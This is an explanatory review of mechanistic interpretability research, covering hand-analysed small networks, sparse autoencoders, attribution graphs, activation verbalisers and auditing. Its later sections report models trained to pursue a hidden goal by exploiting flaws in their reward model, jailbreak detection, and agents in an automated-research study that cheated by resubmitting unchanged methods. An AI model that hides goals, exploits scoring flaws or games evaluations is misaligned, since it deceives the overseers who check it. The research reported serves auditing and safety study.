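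ARC's researchers understood this network well enough to build a perfect version by hand. After the first number *x*, the first neuron holds *x* if *x* is positive, and the second holds −*x* if *x* is negative. After the second number *y*, the first neuron holds *y* − *x* if *y* is larger, and the second holds *x* − *y* if *x* is larger. For the list 3, 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0, which indicates that the first number is smaller, and for 5, 3, they end at 0 and 2.

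The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights don't balance exactly. Its answer depends on a formula, *ax* − *by*, with different values of *a* and *b* for each of six ranges of inputs. In four of these ranges, the network answers correctly as long as the right coefficient is larger. In the other two, *a* and *b* have to be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. From this mismatch, ARC calculated that the network should make one mistake in about 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate by testing the network would have taken tens of thousands of lists.

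The explanation involves about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters accounts for 14 bits, and comparing *a* and *b* in the four easy ranges accounts for 4. The other 22 or so come from finding that *a* and *b* are almost equal in the remaining two ranges. Writing out all ten parameters at 16 bits each would take 160 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, so it is fairly comfortable claiming to understand the network fully.

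The next network has 32 parameters and four neurons, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every range of inputs separately would now take too many steps, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to handle several ranges at once. Their estimate roughly matched the efficiency of random sampling. They think they more or less understand the network, but they are less sure than they were about the first one. They also hand-built a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

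The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking ranges one by one is infeasible for this network because the number of ranges grows exponentially with the length of the list. The explanation would soon be far longer than the weights themselves, which take up 6,912 bits at 16 bits each.

Instead, the researchers looked for features. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number up to the previous step. Another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with the maximum, two of them after leaving out one particular earlier number. Leaving out a number is a sensible way to look for the second-largest number. In the list 2, 9, 4, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out any other number keeps it at 9. The researchers used this idea to build a 99% accurate network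 by hand.

But they could not explain the trained network this way. They covered only five of its 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have many more strong connections. They could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in their own design. Their descriptions were also approximate, and the errors grew as they moved on to more complicated neurons.

ARC argues that large language models can easily do tasks like this one, so anyone who hopes to understand language models fully will almost certainly need to be able to understand networks like these first. An optimist could reply that the small network may be unusually hard to understand because it has so few neurons. ARC's hand-built version needed 22, so a trained network with only 16 probably has to use some of them for more than one purpose. A language model might have enough neurons to do the same task more neatly. But if superposition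 is common, language models are short of neurons too.

### Later attempts

Some readers of ARC's post attempted the challenge. One found a simple formula that closely predicts the activity of four neurons from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

Keane, another reader, sorted the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and three special cases. When Keane replaced every number except the two largest with zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the other eight numbers cause its mistakes. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, so an explanation could safely ignore few of them.

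ARC asked whether this analysis could produce an estimate of the network's accuracy, using correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. Keane was getting close to such an estimate. Once the two largest numbers have arrived, which neurons are on or off at each step is quite stable, so the rest of the calculation is simple multiplication and addition. But the calculation differs for each ordered pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy, and ten positions give 90 such pairs. Keane said the description was still lengthy and partly hand-waving.

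These readers made progress but did not produce a compact explanation. Their results fit two possibilities. A short explanation may exist and they may be close to it, or the network may be a collection of tricks that each need a separate description. The boolean circuit shows that these two cases can look alike until the analysis is finished.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running them. It starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer would change those statistics. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best methods beat random sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

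Such a network has about 330,000 parameters, so ARC can make good estimates for a random network hundreds of times larger than the trained one it failed on. Size alone is therefore not the obstacle. Most of the detail in a random network averages out, but training can make specific, complicated patterns important, and ARC's method would have to track them. ARC has also reported progress on trained networks with two layers, but a general method for trained networks is still a goal.

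*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by ARC's executive director, separates two questions that forecasters often treat as one. The first is whether every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the essay rates as very likely. The second is whether finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Training finds regularities automatically, so ARC hopes a similar process can find their explanations. The essay puts the chance of this below 50%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete at about 10%.

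A forecaster should expect people to do worse than this at reading the explanations themselves, since ARC wants explanations that programs can use. ARC's approach at least offers early evidence because, according to the essay, if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance that its researchers will find out within six to twelve months. Another ARC researcher says they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

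Small networks could provide better evidence if people recorded who tried to explain them and who succeeded. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* publishes small trained networks for people to reverse-engineer, such as one that counts how many different symbols a list contains. The solvers don't choose the networks, which removes one source of selection bias, although the organisers may still prefer puzzles they expect to have a neat answer.

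### Networks with a one-line algorithm

Some much larger networks have turned out to be easier to describe. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published their analysis of a network that adds two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It had more than 200,000 parameters, but its algorithm fits on one line. For inputs *a* and *b*, the network scores each possible answer *c* by adding up terms of the form

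cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for a few values of *k*. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. A single term would not be reliable, because with *k* = 1 an answer that is wrong by one hour still scores 0.998. Several terms together separate the answers clearly. With *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the correct answer scores 5, and one that is wrong by an hour scores about −2.

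This makes it strange that a network with 432 parameters is so much harder to explain. One likely reason is that addition on a clock has an exact mathematical structure that suits a network's arithmetic. Another is that Nanda's team kept training the network long after it had memorised its examples, with a penalty on large weights, which gave it time to replace memorised answers with a tidier method. Companies don't train language models on one small mathematical task until only a tidy method remains, so Nanda's result is weak evidence that language models contain equally short descriptions of everything they do.

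Even in this case, later work revised the first explanation. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that small changes to a network's settings or random starting weights could change the method it used. A short description of one network may therefore fail for another trained in almost the same way, unless the description is as general as the one McCracken and colleagues proposed.

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about networks that combine permutations (ways of rearranging a set of objects). In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks turn each permutation into a table of numbers and multiply the tables. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and concluded that the neurons sort permutations into classes, such as all those that move the first object to third place. Both teams had evidence from inside the networks, but neither explanation was complete.

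One way to settle such a dispute is to compare how much we can prove using each explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, and their method is easy to describe. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copy the number with the most weight.

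Gross and colleagues then used this understanding to prove that the networks must reach a certain accuracy. They measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three main pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
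| Also use the explanation of how it weighs and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the pathways made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered its guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by 25 points. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

The explanation was correct but left out many small effects, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 10,000 leftover effects can each push a score up or down by one unit. If they are independent, they typically add up to about 100 units, but without information about how they combine, a proof must allow for 10,000. In fact, when Gross and colleagues removed the network's small responses to the order of the numbers, its accuracy hardly changed.

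ARC concluded that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. It also explained the same network by estimating the leftover effects instead of assuming the worst about them, and this explanation gave accuracy figures much closer to the truth. A forecaster should therefore not treat the length of a proof as the length of an explanation, although the difference matters if the question is whether people can *guarantee* that a network is safe.

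Proofs can still expose gaps in an explanation that are not visible in diagrams. In 2024 Wilson Wu, Jason Gross and colleagues combined and extended the two explanations of permutation networks. For rearrangements of five objects, the combined explanation let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking the guarantee was about three times faster than trying every input. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, although both had looked convincing.

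### Networks trained to be simple

Developers can try to train a network that has a short explanation, instead of searching for one afterwards. The most developed attempt with language models is OpenAI's weight-sparse networks, which Leo Gao's team described in November 2025. After each training step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights to zero, and it gradually reduces the number it keeps.

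Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a network chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. This usually meant a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct choice a probability of about 86%. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between ordinary and sparse networks is an average over these tasks.

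The three circuits examined by hand were tiny. The one that measures how deeply lists are nested has 7 nodes and 4 connections, even fewer than the quotation-mark circuit. The third tracks a variable's type by copying the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, then later using the name to look up the type. Each circuit took one researcher about a day, whereas ten curve detectors took months in 2020.

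A small circuit for one task covers only part of what its components do, though. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues also found that only some nodes kept the same meaning on all kinds of code. A complete manual would have to describe the other 32 connections and whatever else the nodes do.

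With the total number of parameters fixed, making a network sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves this trade-off and lets the network spread its computation over more neurons. This fits the suggestion that networks are harder to understand when their computation is packed into few neurons. But Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-1, which Gao has proposed as a target, had about 117 million parameters in its ordinary form.

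Sparsity makes each piece of a network easier to read, but a sparse network can also have a great many pieces and take many bits to describe. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits to locate and another 16 bits for its value. A network with ten million nonzero weights would take up about 34 megabytes, more than 100 times the length of the commenter's manual.

Later results suggest how long an explanation of such a network might be. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a large share of all the parameters in a sparse network are already interpretable, because the zeros need no explanation, but this share understates the work that remains. At the 15% success rate of their more interpretable sparse network, researchers could briefly describe 1.5 million of ten million nonzero weights. Ten words about each would come to 15 million words, 300 times the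 length of the 50,000-word manual, and the other 85% would still need explaining. Researchers could shorten the explanation a great deal if many weights turned out to follow the same few patterns.

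## How much of a large language model has been explained

No single percentage measures how much of a large language model people understand. Existing figures measure different things, such as how much of one task's score a circuit reproduces, or how often researchers learn something from a prompt. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that most research addresses only fragments of the larger goal of reverse-engineering a network. A forecaster has to check what each figure is a percentage of before using it.

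### A circuit for one habit of grammar

The circuit that Leo Gao used to measure the field's progress comes from GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model that was not designed to be readable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model supplies a name at the end of a sentence. For example, "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

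Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the network's 144 attention heads account for most of this behavior. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this information to a few heads near the output, which then give little weight to "John" and copy the remaining name. The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They took one head's activity from a sentence with three unrelated names and substituted it into the original run along a single route. A drop in the preference for "Mary" showed that the head contributed to the answer.

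They measured this preference as the gap between the network's raw scores for the two names. The average gap was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". When they fixed every head outside the circuit at its average activity, the gap fell to 87% of that size, which makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable.

The 87% figure overstates how complete the explanation is. When the researchers removed the main heads that copy the name, the gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They added eight of these backups to the circuit, then looked for other omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network and comparing the resulting gaps. The two gaps were similar when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for removals that would make the gaps differ most, the difference reached 3.09, which is also 87% of the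 original gap. A simpler circuit without the backups came even closer to the network's original gap, so matching that gap doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

The explanation also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the layers of neurons running throughout, and the network can't do the task if all of those layers except the first are removed.

Still, the circuit led to a successful prediction. If the network relies on detecting the repeated name, adding "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence should cause errors. With such additions, the network wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

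In 2022 this was a good reason to raise a forecast for (b), people's ability to answer any specific question about a network. It should hardly have changed a forecast for (a), one person explaining all of a network's performance, because explaining most of just one grammatical behavior took 18% of the heads.

### Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

Attention heads often have several jobs, so researchers looked for smaller units. Sparse autoencoders became the most popular way to find them. The method has four steps:

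1. Run a language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Each token gives a list of numbers, *x*.
2. Train an encoder to turn *x* into a much longer list, *z*, in which almost every entry is zero.
3. At the same time, train a decoder to rebuild *x* by adding up directions *d*ⱼ, each multiplied by the matching entry *z*ⱼ.
4. Read the passages that most strongly activate each entry and give it a label, such as "legal terms".

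In the standard version, training lowers

‖*x* − Σ*z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ‖² + *λ*Σ|*z*ⱼ|.

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises activity, which keeps most entries at zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the reconstruction error falls as a power law with the amount of computation used for training. It also notes that a lower error doesn't necessarily mean better features, because using more features makes a low error easier to achieve.

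In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show that an autoencoder can have a low error and still miss most of the features in its data. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four popular autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. If real networks are similar, autoencoders will miss most of the rare features, which are the ones researchers most need help with. The problem may be fixable, since one design recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

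Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, but forced some of them to keep their directions or activation patterns at or near random starting values. These partly random versions did almost as well on the usual tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
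| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these versions could still learn, because their directions could move fairly far from where they started. But the comparison shows that a forecaster should give little weight to an announcement that most of an autoencoder's features have sensible labels.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of a test of their usefulness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They had expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to handle new kinds of jailbreak better than the probe.

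The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature could separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe that used the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

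The features did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless requests in their data were formatted differently. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also catch such flaws. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same team says promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method to compare against.

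These results should lower forecasts that depend on sparse autoencoders in their present form. They are weaker evidence that networks have no readable structure, since the method may have missed it. The linear probe's success is encouraging for (c), understanding that is good enough for particular uses, because developers can detect harmful requests from a model's activity without knowing how the model represents harm.

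### Anthropic's attribution graphs

A feature shows what a network represents at one point, but not how it gets from the prompt to the answer. In March 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way to trace the steps in between, called an attribution graph. They make one as follows:

1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the original network's layers of neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features with few active at once, but it predicts what the neurons will output instead of rebuilding the activity it receives.
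2. They put the transcoder in place of the neurons and keep the original attention heads. This is the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, they correct each layer's output so that it matches the original exactly. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine where each head looks.
4. Each feature's input is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the corrections. They draw these contributions as arrows and delete the weak ones.
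5. They group similar features by hand and test the result by suppressing or strengthening those features in the original network.

The corrections hide a large gap between the replacement model and the original. Without them, the replacement model for an 18-layer test network predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. The researchers tested fairly hard tokens, leaving out any that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence. The corrected version always matches the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is true only for the prompt it was made for.

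*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" produced the circuit that Amodei described, which runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The circuit also included a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", which gives it the same wiring as the feed-forward loop in *E. coli*.

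The researchers then checked the graph against the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for saying a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain.

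Some graphs also contradicted the researchers' expectations. They had guessed that the model improvised its rhymes, but in one poem it activated features for "rabbit" before starting the second line, which ended with that word. They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is more useful than another good example because it counts failures. In the study of 20 random behaviours proposed earlier, the same success rate would mean five successes, which would favour the hypothesis that 10% of behaviours have clean circuits over the hypothesis that 50% do by only about two to one. Lindsey and colleagues'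 estimate is weaker evidence still, because they did not draw their prompts at random and "satisfying" is a loose standard.

### What the scores leave out

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained corrections. The *completeness* score gives partial credit for each step whose inputs come from features. The *replacement* score counts only influence that researchers can trace through features all the way from the prompt to the answer. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61.

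Replacement is lower because gaps add up along a path. If features supply 90% of the input at each of five steps, researchers can follow only about 59% of the influence from start to finish. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* reported a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement of 0.617 for a new type of transcoder, averaged over 100 prompts. These are slightly higher than the 0.894 and 0.577 for an older design with the same number of active features. These scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's figures, which come from different models and prompts.

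Neither score means that people understand 60% or 90% of the model. The graphs take attention patterns as given, and sometimes these are the most interesting part. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Tools on Neuronpedia, a public website for studying features and circuits, can now trace attention too, so this gap may shrink.

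The scores also don't measure whether a person can follow the graph. Even after researchers delete the weak arrows, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. When the method works, a trained researcher can usually see the overall picture within an hour or two, but only by simplifying the graph further. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to group the features automatically. On two graphs about capital cities, the simplified versions had average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness.

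Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoders grew. A larger transcoder can therefore leave less of the model unexplained but make the full explanation longer.

The graphs are also less reliable when they span many layers. When researchers alter a feature, the corrected replacement model predicts the effect on the original model's next layer fairly well, but its errors grow over later layers. A graph may therefore show the correct output but misrepresent how the original model produced it.

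The graphs should raise a forecast for (b), because they let researchers answer some questions about a commercial model that they could not have answered by talking to it. They should slightly lower a forecast for (a). Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was "massive complexity" even in simple contexts, and they think only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Pessimists predicted this complexity, although better units might make the graphs smaller.

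### When several explanations fit

Other groups soon reproduced the method on smaller models whose weights are public. In August 2025 Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath reviewed this work with researchers from several organisations. The replications confirmed many of the original findings and usually produced sensible graphs, but with some missing pieces. In many cases, there were so many corrections that researchers could not trace the important circuits at all. The successful replications make it much less likely that the findings were peculiar to Anthropic's model or team, but they don't show that the explanations are complete.

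The review also describes two accounts of how language models add. Attribution graphs show features that work like entries in a table. One such feature is for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Other researchers found that models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation. Both accounts have experimental support. The graphs may miss the spiral because transcoders break it into pieces and each graph covers one sum instead of addition in general.

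Researchers had partly worked out how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They had found neurons that suppress years before the first one and promote years after it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a transcoder for the same network, whose replacement model chose the right token 59% of the time. Some of the transcoder's features promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, and one was active only when the war began between 1706 and 1714. The features made sense, but they were not the parts that the earlier researchers had found.

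Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that interpretability research's tests never led to a single explanation in their experiments. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal activity.

Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check for "left only" and "right only" and accept either. Both methods give the same outputs, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues found that the tests researchers use for this can still leave more than one candidate explanation.

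This should lower a forecast for (a) if (a) requires people to find the one true explanation. It matters less if (a) accepts any explanation that passes the tests, and even less for (c). Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic option of requiring only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. Rival explanations can also turn out to be versions of the same idea, as McCracken and colleagues argued for modular addition.

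The measures can also disagree. In one experiment in the August 2025 review, researchers trained transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. A standard measure of the difference improved clearly, falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. A forecaster who asks whether researchers will explain 90% of a model by 2030 has to name the measure in advance, or both sides may be able to claim they were right.

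### Splitting up weights instead of activity

Some researchers think the corrections and missing structure are signs that activity is the wrong thing to split up. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey split up a network's weights instead. They look for pieces that add up to the original weights. Each piece responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output, and the network should need only a few pieces for any one input. To enforce this, training repeatedly removes random amounts of the pieces that seem unnecessary and checks that the output stays the same.

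An advantage of this method is that the pieces add up to the network itself, so there is no separate replacement model that might work differently. The researchers tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms better than an earlier version had. This is the right kind of test because the results can be checked against a known answer. But it gives no error rate for language models, so it should raise a forecast for (a) or (b) only slightly.

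### Descriptions in words

Another approach is to train a language model to explain activations in ordinary language. Barez and colleagues call such a model an "activation verbaliser". Researchers take activations from the model they want to study, insert them into the verbaliser and ask it a question, such as what the first model is trying to do. They train the verbaliser on many examples where they already know the answer.

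If the prompt is about a bank robbery, a verbaliser can output that the model is processing something about crime without using any information from the activations. In 2025 Millicent Li and colleagues found that verbalisers could succeed on popular tests without any access to the activations they were supposed to describe. The descriptions also often reflected information stored in the verbaliser rather than in the model being described.

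A better test is to train a model to hold a secret that does not appear in the prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues did this in *Activation Oracles* (2025). Their verbalisers could recover such secrets even though they had never trained on activations from a model with a secret. On four practical tests, the verbalisers matched or beat other methods that use a model's internals, and on three of them they beat every other method compared.

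This should raise a forecast for (c). It should also slightly raise the chance that users will one day get true reasons for an AI system's choices. AI researchers thought that unlikely by 2028. It is almost no evidence for (a), because the verbaliser is itself a large network that nobody understands, and a correct sentence about a secret doesn't explain how the model computes anything.

### Looking for a planted goal

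Auditing exercises test understanding more directly, because the auditors have to find an answer that someone else already knows. In the exercise that Amodei described, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The model learned about invented flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then learned to exploit them. Four teams who knew nothing about this had to find out what was wrong with the model.

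Three of the teams succeeded, using several methods, including sparse autoencoders, studying the model's behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. The result is good evidence that access beyond conversation helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Four teams and one model are also a very small sample.

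Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in a model with the same kind of goal. They were surprised to find that features for the scoring system's flaws were active in every conversation with a user, even when the flaws were irrelevant. An auditor could look for other goals by checking which features are always active. But the researchers already knew about this goal, and they warn that their method would probably miss many important problems. They think that finding nothing wrong with a model should only very modestly reduce the suspicion that it is dangerous.

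*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent tried to identify the behaviours using different sets of tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only generated varied prompts and analysed the replies. Some tools that worked well by themselves helped the agent little, apparently because it had more trouble using clues than finding them.

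The audits are evidence that developers will be able to find many planted faults, but much weaker evidence that they will find them through interpretability. It is harder to say whether either result carries over to faults that nobody planted, since a goal that arises by accident may be less tidy than one that researchers designed.

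## Whether larger models and AI researchers make understanding easier

Most of these results come from human researchers studying networks that are small or already out of date. The results could be a poor guide to the coming decades because networks are becoming more capable, which could make them easier or harder to understand, and because AI agents are doing more of the research.

### Olah's conjecture

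Evan Hubinger described what Chris Olah expected from more capable networks in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post that Olah confirmed in a comment was fairly accurate. Olah thought networks would pass through four stages as they improved:

1. Very simple models are easy to read. A linear formula for house prices, for example, has one number that shows what an extra bedroom adds.
2. More capable networks are confusing. They don't have the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones that only roughly match the real thing.
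3. Better networks can express the right concepts, so they become clearer again.
4. Beyond roughly human level, the concepts stay crisp but become more and more alien to people.

Olah's example was that InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, is easier to understand than AlexNet, an older and less accurate one. Greater size can't explain this, because InceptionV1 has only about 7 million parameters and AlexNet has about 60 million. The conjecture is therefore mainly about how well a network performs rather than how large it is.

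If Olah is right, today's difficulties may be temporary, and networks will be clearest at around human level. But he didn't expect short explanations even then. He imagined turning a network back into readable code, which he thought might be as long as the tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Programmers can work out what any part of Linux does, but nobody knows all of it. This kind of success would be closer to (b), people being able to answer any specific question about a network, than to (a), one person explaining all of its performance.

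Hubinger suspected that networks would seem to become less readable in the fourth stage only because unaided humans were reading them. A person working with AI assistants might still understand them.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed the post and found the evidence weak. Image classifiers seem to use nearly human concepts, but Filan thought researchers couldn't be confident of this until they knew how the networks construct those concepts. Clear concepts may also be hard to find. People understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists can't recover them in detail from the brain's wiring.

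### Tests of the conjecture

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image classifiers with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, using 84 randomly chosen units (neurons or similar small parts) from each. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it most and nine that activated it least, then guessed which of two new pictures would activate it more. More than 1,900 people took part.

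With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer networks was easier to read than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the two newest designs did worse. So readability seems to have stopped improving after the gain Olah had noticed from AlexNet to InceptionV1, although accuracy kept rising.

The 80% figure also overstates how understandable the units are, because the two new pictures were extreme cases. When Zimmermann and colleagues retested two of the networks with slightly less extreme pictures, scores fell sharply. Participants could recognise what activated a unit most strongly but had a much poorer idea of how it behaved otherwise.

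Because the researchers chose units at random, this is better evidence about typical units than a well-explained example would be. But if networks spread features over many neurons, the features could become clearer even if the neurons don't. Training on 400 million pictures instead of about a million seemed to make later layers clearer, though it may have made earlier ones less clear.

Suppose a forecaster gave Olah's conjecture a 50% chance of being right about networks below human level. Suppose also that the forecaster put the chance of these results at 30% if the conjecture is right, because the improvement might not show up in single units, and at 90% if it is wrong. The forecaster should then lower the 50% to 25%. A defender could reply that the newest classifiers already match people at sorting these pictures, so they belong in the fourth stage, where readability falls. The conjecture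 would be testable only if its supporters said in advance which stage each network is in.

The evidence on language models is less direct. Leo Gao's team benefited from widening its sparse networks, which fits Olah's idea that networks are confusing when they lack capacity, but the team had designed those networks to be readable. Gröger and colleagues corrected for size and found a weaker case that ordinary networks settle on the same clear concepts as they grow.

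Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they work may widen. This could happen even if every concept became clearer, because a more capable model probably has more concepts to explain.

The limited evidence on the fourth stage is more encouraging. AlphaZero became far better at chess than any human by playing only against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, so a network can surpass humans and still use many familiar ideas. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, a similar program for Go, Olah guessed that it had ideas human players lacked, but hoped people could learn them with effort. He expected this to take more effort as networks moved further into the fourth stage.

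### AI agents as researchers

AI systems already do parts of interpretability research. They write descriptions of features and weights, group the features in attribution graphs, and investigate models with planted faults. One reason to automate this work is that asking people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that repeating their experiment on all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1, a tiny model by today's standards, would cost about $25,000.

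Agents can also run whole research projects when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy and complying with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour, checked its score and tried again.

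The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and on larger models. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers each had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score.

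Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. This is much like testing wrong explanations until one passes by luck. The hidden tests help expose such methods. But the agents were trying to change the models' behaviour rather than explain it, so their success shows that they can do research but doesn't show that they can make networks understandable.

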